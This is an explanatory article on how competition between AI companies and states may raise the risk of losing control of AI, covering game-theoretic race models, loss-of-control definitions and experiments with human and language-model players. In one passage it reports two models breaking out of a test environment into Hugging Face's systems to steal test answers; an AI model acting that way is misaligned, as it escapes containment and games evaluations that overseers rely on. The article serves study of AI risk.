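# Competitive pressure to deploy AI that cannot be controlled, as a source of existential risk

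## What is the argument that racing makes AI more dangerous?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and so are several companies. The American frontier companies, which build models at or near the highest level of capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Chinese developers are some months behind. The historian Niall Ferguson opens his 2026 piece in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* with the phrase "two barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers.

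Some researchers, and now many people at those companies, think this competition raises existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They argue that competitors can create this danger without intending harm, when each builds or uses a system before anyone knows how to control it, for reasons that seem sensible from its own position.

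The argument runs in five steps:

1. Developers may build AI that people cannot control.
2. Using such a system could be catastrophic for everyone, its builder included.
3. Precautions cost time or money.
4. A competitor who takes precautions may lose to one who does not.
5. So competition brings such systems into use sooner, or with less protection, than the competitors would choose if they could decide together.

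The last step in the argument is that rivalry adds risk the rivals themselves do not want, on top of any carelessness a company might show without competitors. Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no competitor can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two companies can each test a new system for a year or for a month, and both would prefer that everyone test for a year. If each still gains by cutting its own testing to a month, whatever the other does, then the equilibrium is for both to test for a month, and either company would lose by testing for a year on its own. Competitive deployment pressure is this incentive to build or use a system sooner, or with fewer precautions, because a rival might get ahead.

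### Control, and the lack of it

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Definitions vary, mostly over whether the loss has to last. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025): people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

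Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, responded to this disagreement by sorting cases into degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The argument about existential risk concerns strict loss of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also treat control as a matter of degree, but define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

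An uncontrollable AI is a system that its developers cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down with the methods they have when they use it. This definition covers both systems that nobody has yet worked out how to control and systems that could never be controlled.

If methods for controlling AI are possible but not yet developed, developers need time to find them, and racing reduces that time. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) took this view in an early academic statement of the racing argument. They thought it "very probable" that developers could avoid disaster given abundant time and careful, centralised effort. If control is impossible in principle, waiting merely postpones the danger, and the only safe course is not to build the system. Racing still does harm in that case, because it leaves less time in which people could discover that control is impossible and agree to stop. Stix and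 colleagues hold a position in between. They argue that even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, ordinary malfunctions could still cause a loss of control, so society would have to keep guarding against one indefinitely.

### The capability date and the control date

Much of the argument turns on which of two dates comes first. The capability date is when AI could outrun human control. The control date is when people achieve full control, meaning justified high confidence that they can direct, correct and shut down AI systems more capable than themselves. (The word "justified" matters. A company whose powerful system happens to obey, when nobody had good grounds to expect it, has been lucky.)

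The argument is much weaker if people learn to control powerful AI before they can build it. If the ability to build it comes first, there is a period when people can build systems they cannot control. The danger then depends on how long that period lasts and on the hazard during it, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if the hazard is 1% a month and the gap is two years, the chance of catastrophe before the control date is $1-0.99^{24}$, or about 21%. If racing brings the capability date forward by six months and pushes the control date back by six, the gap grows to three years and the chance rises to about 30%. If competitors also skimp on precautions and the hazard doubles to 2% a month, the chance rises to about 52%. If full control is impossible, the gap never closes, and any constant hazard, however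 small, eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain.

Racing brings the capability date forward because rivals spend more on capability, and perhaps because they hand more of the research to AI. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, appeals to developers in a hurry. Racing also delays the control date if developers put staff, computing power and testing time into the next model instead of into safety. Some choices move both dates. Shulman and Armstrong gave the example of extra computing power, which lets AI systems run faster than people can think or in very many copies. This speeds up progress and also makes detailed human supervision infeasible.

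Racing can also help safety research, because researchers need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for slowing down now, but he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. If he is right, some of the progress that racing produces also brings forward the date when AI can be controlled. Whether racing makes AI more dangerous then depends on whether it brings forward the arrival of dangerous AI by more than it brings forward that date.

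### Building and using, companies and states

A race to develop, meaning a race to build a system first, mainly widens the gap between the two dates. A race to put a system to real use first, or a race to deploy, mainly raises the hazard during that gap because, as Bengio and colleagues describe, deployers under pressure may drop costly safeguards such as limits on what a system can reach and which actions it is allowed to take.

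Deployment includes a company's internal use of its own system as well as public release. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use the most advanced systems internally first. A company that delays a product launch but lets the same model write its code has deployed the model, and its customers and regulators may not know.

Danger can arise even earlier, during development. Shulman and Armstrong contrasted AI with the atomic bomb, where nearly all the danger lay in use. Manhattan Project scientists did consider whether a test explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but concluded from informal calculations that it almost certainly would not. Shulman and Armstrong expected development to carry a much larger share of the risk with AI, because a system could behave well while it was weak and under test, then do great harm once it was powerful. In July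 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small-scale case of harm before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two of the company's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

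Competition between companies also differs from competition between states. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share, while a state may hold back on safety rules out of fear for its security if it thinks other countries have none. A government can impose one rule on every company in its territory, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. The mere belief that there is a race may also be dangerous. In 2023 Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* drew a parallel with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers built up their arsenal for fear of a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

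The race between states and the race between companies reinforce each other. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI, so the race between states gives companies a reason to keep racing each other.

### From an academic worry to an employees' statement

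Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good worried decades ago that machines might escape human control, but the argument about racing came later. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong described a race between states as a collective action problem, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which they wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, turned the idea into a formal model in which rival teams reduce their precautions in response to one another.

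The argument reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) described an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose it if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the companies went on training larger models.

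By the summer of 2026 similar warnings were coming from inside the companies. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing and disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its internal code. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A week later employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

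The signatories saw a real risk that AI progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". Their request was more modest than the one in 2023. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

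The statement shows that many insiders believe the fourth step of the argument, though it is weaker evidence that the step is true. People inside a race are well placed to feel its pressure, but it is also convenient for a company to believe that its rivals leave it no choice.

### Which steps are in dispute

Experts disagree most about the first two steps. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires AI systems that are able to undermine control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Some experts expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find human extinction plausible. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's disclosure, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed only early signs of the relevant capabilities.

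*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks) could endanger the state that builds it. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would overwhelm any rival's armed forces. But a system that strong would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. This argument works only against someone who accepts the assumption about military power, and it does not establish how likely a loss of control is.

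Hardly anyone denies that some precautions are costly. The third step is disputable where safety helps sell the product, and Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

The fourth step depends on how much it matters to be first. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones were not ruined by the delay. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI might be different, because if AI speeds up its own development enough, a lag of a few months could leave a rival many generations of technology behind. Katzke and Futerman reply that if progress is gradual, other states can keep rough parity. People also disagree about whether the race is the main danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, weighs the race against the uncertain period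 before anyone has AI of general, human-level ability.

Someone who accepts the first four steps can still question the fifth. Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think states instead face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint is then also a Nash equilibrium, and a reliable way for each side to check on the other could be enough to keep both from racing.

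## Why would a rational competitor risk a disaster that harms everyone?

A disaster that kills everyone also kills the people who caused it, so even a selfish company has a reason to prevent one. Game theorists and economists have modeled whether that reason is strong enough when a rival may deploy first, and in most of their models it isn't. Each competitor accepts a slightly higher risk of disaster to reduce its risk of losing. When they all do this, their gains against one another largely cancel out, but the added danger remains.

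### A race in which carelessness buys speed

In the simplest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong and colleagues, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c-s$, wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

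A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. (The model leaves out teams that would rather have the disaster.)

The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If $\mu$ is 10, a reckless team seldom beats a more skilled, cautious one, but if $\mu$ is 0.1, it nearly always does.

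In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would win anyway, so all the danger comes from rivalry. The amount of danger depends on what the teams know.

**Nobody knows any capability.** In the first case, teams don't know even their own capability. For example, a company may know its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. All the teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$.

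Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. A win is worth $s$ to it and a rival's win $s(1-e)$, so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, $se$, and the cut gains the team $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. That costs it $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

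$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{disaster risk}=1-\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

When two teams compete with $e=1$ and $\mu=1.5$, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If one team raised its safety by 0.01, it would gain 0.005 in expected payoff, because it wins half the time. But its chance of winning would fall by about 0.0067, and a win is worth 0.75, so it would also lose about 0.005, leaving it no reason to change its safety level.

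Both teams would still prefer a safer race. If both chose complete safety, each would have a 50% chance of winning without a disaster, compared with 37.5% in equilibrium. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, shows that for a given number of competitors and level of enmity, a competitor's average payoff is proportional to average safety, so added risk lowers the average payoff.

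**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability $x$ now chooses a safety level $s(x)$. The most capable team always wins in this equilibrium, so a team's chance of winning is $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$, the probability that all the others are weaker. Balancing gain and cost as before gives $s(x)\,e(n-1)=x\,(1-s'(x))$. The slope $s'(x)$ appears because slightly stronger rivals are also slightly more careful, which makes them easier to overtake. The solution is

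$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

up to a maximum of 1. The winner's capability averages $\mu n/(n+1)$, so the disaster risk is

$$1-\frac{\mu n}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} \quad \text{if } \mu<en-e+1, \qquad \frac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

In the example, a team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 1, its safety averages 0.5, and the risk is 50%.

**Everyone knows every capability.** What matters now is the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$. If it accepts defeat it gets $(1-e)s$. It accepts defeat as long as $s-\Delta$ is no greater than $(1-e)s$, or in other words as long as $s$ is no greater than $\Delta/e$. The leader therefore chooses $s=\Delta/e$, the most safety it can afford without tempting the second team, or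 complete safety if the gap is larger than $e$. Averaging over all possible gaps gives a disaster risk of

$$1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \quad \text{if } \mu<e, \qquad 1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

For the two teams in the example this comes to about 52%.

The same formulas show what happens with more teams or less enmity, keeping $\mu$ at 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
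|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e=1$ | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, $e=1$ | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 33% | 30% |

With no information, five teams face a 70% risk of disaster. Each team wins only one race in five, so its own carelessness seldom harms it, but it gains as much as before from cutting safety. Halving the enmity between two teams halves what each gains by overtaking the other, which reduces the risk to zero when they have no information.

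Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, merging teams, and steering research toward approaches in which skimping on safety gains little speed.

More teams don't always increase the risk, though. When teams know only their own capability, the less capable ones take the risks, and with many teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. At $e=1$ and $\mu=8$, the formulas give a 2.1% risk of disaster with two teams and 1.6% with five.

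### When knowing more makes the race worse

Surprisingly, ignorance is safest. The reason is easiest to see at $e=1$, where a team that doesn't know its capability chooses a safety level of $\mu/n$. A team that does know chooses $x/n$, which equals $\mu/n$ if it has the highest possible capability and is lower otherwise. Private knowledge therefore makes no team more careful, and it makes weaker teams less careful because they know they need to take risks to win.

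Public information is dangerous when the two best teams are close in skill. If the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and a disaster is 90% likely, however skilled both teams are. This matters most when skill counts for a lot. At $\mu=10$ with two teams and $e=1$, the risk is zero with no information, 1.3% with private information and almost 10% with public information. Public information is riskier here because the teams are close far more often than they are both weak, which is the only case where private information is dangerous.

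When enmity is lower, public information can be safer than private information, as in the bottom row of the table. A team that knows it is well behind and doesn't mind losing so much has little reason to take risks.

These results rest on an assumption that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a lottery between two states. If their scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

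$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)},$$

where $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. At $m=1$, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning. At $m=6$ it gives 95%, and as $m$ grows without limit the model turns into the earlier one.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness reduces risk. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness ($m$) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Ignorance of one's own capability is still at least as safe as private knowledge, though it is hard to see how a government could use this.

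So it may be safer for rivals to reveal their capabilities early in a technology's development, when luck matters a lot, and more dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that standard, today's race to build AI is probably more decisive than it was ten years ago, since each frontier model builds on the last. But nobody has measured $m$ for any real race, and competitors' beliefs about it also affect their behaviour, so hype about rapid and certain progress can increase the danger even if it is wrong.

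Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. This is more realistic for AI, where several developers test powerful systems during the race. As the loser's share of responsibility for safety rises from zero to half, the race becomes more dangerous in all three information cases. Caution still slows each state down just as much, but now it only partly determines whether that state avoids a disaster. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, and therefore the less careful one.

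Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical cases, including the "missile gap". The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but in 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. They think that a credible display of the real Soviet arsenal might have prevented the American buildup. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up the race by publicly revealing a close rival, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

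These cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of gap (small or large) and information (public or private). They also show how hard states raced rather than how many precautions they dropped. The Manhattan Project is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their findings. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. Spending on the project grew to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and the United States went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it would ignite the atmosphere.

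### When the cost of ruin cancels out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that competitors with the highest level of enmity consider a disaster no worse than a rival's success. A natural objection is that extinction is far worse than losing a race, so rivals would surely stop if the potential outcome were terrible enough.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In this model, first released in December 2025, two states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people can. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system does what its owner intends and produces a value $V$. The other state, the follower, gets a share $S$ of this, close to zero if the winner takes all. With probability $1-\pi$ the system ruins both states, at a cost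 $D$ to each. Their expected payoffs are

$$\text{Leader}=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad \text{Follower}=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

A state wants to deploy first if leading pays better than following. The term for ruin, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels from the comparison. What remains is the condition

$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. It doesn't depend on $D$ at all. Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

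$$V>\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

This is the survival threshold, and it rises with $D$. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". There, each state deploys early to avoid coming second, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

For illustration, let $V$ be 100, $D$ 200, $I$ 10, $S$ zero and $\pi$ one half. The preemption threshold is then 20 and the survival threshold is 220, so a prize of 100 is well inside the region between them. The leader expects to lose 60 and the follower 100, so each would rather lead. If the loss from ruin doubles to 400, the survival threshold rises to 420 but the preemption threshold stays at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making anyone more cautious.

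Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm a war would do to it is a reason not to strike. Waiting to deploy AI does not protect a competitor from a rival's uncontrollable AI.

The argument becomes more troubling if each state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra advantage, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

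$$D\,(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

If the cost of ruin, $D$, is 200, a state that believes it has a 50% chance of success and its rival has a 40% chance gains an extra 20 by going first. This extra gain grows with $D$, so those who worry most about extinction can have the strongest reason to race. Tan points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work by claiming that it would be worse to leave the field to others.

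This is also why Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious AI disaster that falls short of extinction, would slow the race. If the disaster persuades people that ruin would be worse than they had thought, it raises $D$, but $D$ does not affect the decision. If each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, the warning may even make them race faster. Tan expects such a disaster to help only if governments respond by changing what competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by making a developer forfeit money for deploying an uncertified system.

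### What the cancellation leaves out

Tan's two equations cover a state that deploys and a state whose rival deploys, but not the case where both hold back. In the example, each state gets zero if neither deploys, which is much better than losing 60. So neither would want to deploy if it were confident that the other would wait.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) puts this option back in. Let $W$ be the value of winning, $D$ the cost of doom and $p$ the chance that a new superintelligence causes doom. If the other side builds, you do better by building too, for Tan's reason. If the other side doesn't build, building gives you $(1-p)W-pD$ and holding back gives you zero. Holding back is better whenever

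$$p>\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium only if the risk of disaster is high enough, and the worse the disaster would be, the lower that threshold is. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the risk must be above 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Below the threshold the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the race is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

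A decision-maker might still value winning enormously. One reader of the post suggested that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see the choice as dying or living almost forever.

Tan anticipates part of this criticism. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, cooperation can be stable when the potential harm is severe enough. Tan replies that their model describes rivals who have not yet started racing, while Tan's own describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will deploy. That is a reasonable defence, but it reduces Tan's result to the much narrower claim that the prospect of ruin does not deter a state already certain its rival will deploy.

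The cancellation also requires the danger to be exactly the same no matter who deploys or when. If a rival would deploy more safely, the saviour premium becomes negative and gives a reason to wait. In the example, with $D$ at 200, a state with a 50% chance of success should let its rival go first if it thinks the rival's chance is above 70%. With $D$ at 400, that threshold falls to 60%, so in this case a greater catastrophe does make a state more cautious.

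This could happen even between equally careful states. Tan assumes that $\pi$ rises with the time spent on safety research. If one state's restraint delays the first deployment by a year, the rival's system will have had another year of safety work. Tan compares the two payoffs at a single moment, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of that extra year.

The claim about warning shots has a similar gap. Developers might learn from a disaster that $D$ is larger than they believed, but they might also learn that their methods of control are worse, which would lower $\pi$. The preemption threshold does depend on $\pi$, because a state collects the prize only if its system obeys. If $\pi$ falls from 50% to 5% in the example, the threshold rises from 20 to 200, and a prize of 100 no longer justifies going first, though a prize of 1,000 still does. A disaster that made developers less confident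 in their methods could therefore slow them even if the rivalry didn't change.

### More companies, less safety

Tan considers two states. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the effect of adding more competitors. In its model, each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

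If more companies split the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Since the total is fixed, extra money can't explain this result.

The expected value of achieving AGI also depends on the number of companies. It is positive below a critical number and negative above it, but companies race even when it is negative. Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is close to Tan's reasoning, except that here companies race at an expected loss only when there are enough of them.

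Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of competitors is below the critical number, because companies can put more into both speed and safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it. A limit on computing power might therefore reduce safety in an industry with only a few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour reducing the number of competitors in some circumstances and then supporting those that remain.

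In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that slows everyone relieves each company of the pressure to neglect safety in order to keep up. This could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, though a company might also ask for rules it expects to hurt its rivals more than itself.

### How much depends on the assumptions

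These models share several simplifications, which mostly make racing look more attractive than it may be.

All the models assume that being first is very valuable. If the second competitor also does well, much of the danger disappears. In Tan's model, if the follower gets half the value, it never has a reason to go first, and the risk of ruin deters deployment again. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis that builds on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, uses the aftermath of the Second World War as a rough guide to "enmity", the model's measure of how badly losers fare. By 1980 Japan's GDP per person was about 77% of America's, which suggests an enmity of 0.2 or 0.3. With enmity at 0.25, the two-team example gives disaster risks of zero, 23% and 16% in the three information cases. One defeated country is weak evidence about AI, though, and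 enmity could be far higher if recursive self-improvement gives the first developer a lasting lead.

An advantage to moving second can even make competitors wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies deploy too early when there is a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Early deployment becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that is behind its rival does not use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the two are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is weak.

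In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, speed matters only for winning, so a sensible planner would choose complete safety. But if AI makes people richer, a planner may accept some danger to get it sooner. In one of Currie's examples, the planner accepts a survival probability of 0.67 in return for growth, and a close race lowers it to 0.25. Rivalry causes only that drop, not the whole risk. A leader that is far enough ahead chooses the same level of risk as the planner and still wins.

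In Armstrong's model, all teams choose their level of safety once and at the same time, so no team can reward a rival's restraint or respond when a rival speeds up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing is the best policy whatever the other side does, partly because a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its competitors then slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two companies keep choosing how fast to advance, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. All these models assume that competitors act rationally, and laboratory race games can test whether people do.

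**Safety and speed.** Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that safety only slows a team down. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in some respects and also easier to sell. Suppose that each unit of safety still slows a team by one unit, but the improved product makes up a quarter of that loss. The score becomes $c-0.75s$, which has the same effect as raising $\mu$ from 1.5 to 2, because carelessness now gains less compared with skill. For two teams with $e=1$, the disaster risk falls from 25% to zero with no information, from 50% to 33% with private information, and from 52% to 42% with public information. If the improved product makes up the whole loss, being careful no longer reduces a team's chance of winning, so every team chooses complete safety.

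However, the result depends on how much the last, least profitable precautions slow a team. Suppose the first half of complete safety doesn't slow a team at all, because customers want it, and the second half still slows it at the original rate. With no information, the two teams again choose 0.75, and the risk is still 25%. They were already taking the precautions customers want, and they are as tempted as before to skip the rest. The first half does protect against the worst outcomes when teams know more. No team gains speed by going below it, so the risk can't exceed 50% whoever wins.

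Companies can compete sincerely on reliability and still neglect other precautions. Months of extra testing on a finished model, or strict limits on its use inside the company, may add little that customers would pay for. Companies are most likely to cut these precautions short when a rival is making progress.

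## Do people and organisations take more risk when they race?

People may be more cautious or more reckless than the rational competitors in the formal models. Nobody can test this with real companies and dangerous AI, so the evidence comes from a game played for small sums, a branch of biology where scientists compete to publish first, role-playing exercises, and past races over other technologies.

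### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 players. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

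The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. This gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

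Even when the maximum risk, $p$, is 90%, players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. The chance of a setback is then only 10%, and the player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, and each can expect $68(1-p)$ points. That is 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, slightly more than they would earn by both playing Safe, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Only the two riskier versions therefore contain the trap that the models describe.

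Fernández Domingos and Han compared people's choices with an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) later reconstructed that model and reported what it predicts when that tendency is strong.

| Maximum risk | Expected points if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices people made (from round 2) |
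|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

People responded to the danger much less than the model predicts. They were more cautious than predicted at 10% and 60% risk, and far more reckless at 90%. The results supported neither of the experiment's two preregistered hypotheses, that players would be safer at 90% than at 60% and that their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they raced. The 10% group, which the experimenters added later, did choose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. The model matched the human data only with a lot of random choice and a weak tendency to copy success. Some players may not have been calculating at all, since choosing at random would also produce a figure near 50%.

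The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one of the regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the objection that racing makes the other side more likely to race. However, the experimenters found the pattern only when they explored the data after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

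The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker still. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players who were behind were more likely to choose it only in a more complicated regression, and clearly so only after rounds in which both players chose Safe. Even that result is barely statistically significant when the regression accounts for each player's first move ($p=0.048$), and it is not significant otherwise ($p=0.113$).

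A larger limitation of the experiment is that nobody played the same game without a rival. It can therefore show how people behave during a race, but not whether racing makes them take more risk.

### The same game with AI players

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues published results for seven language models in the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of choosing Unsafe varied far more between models than it did for people across risk levels. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

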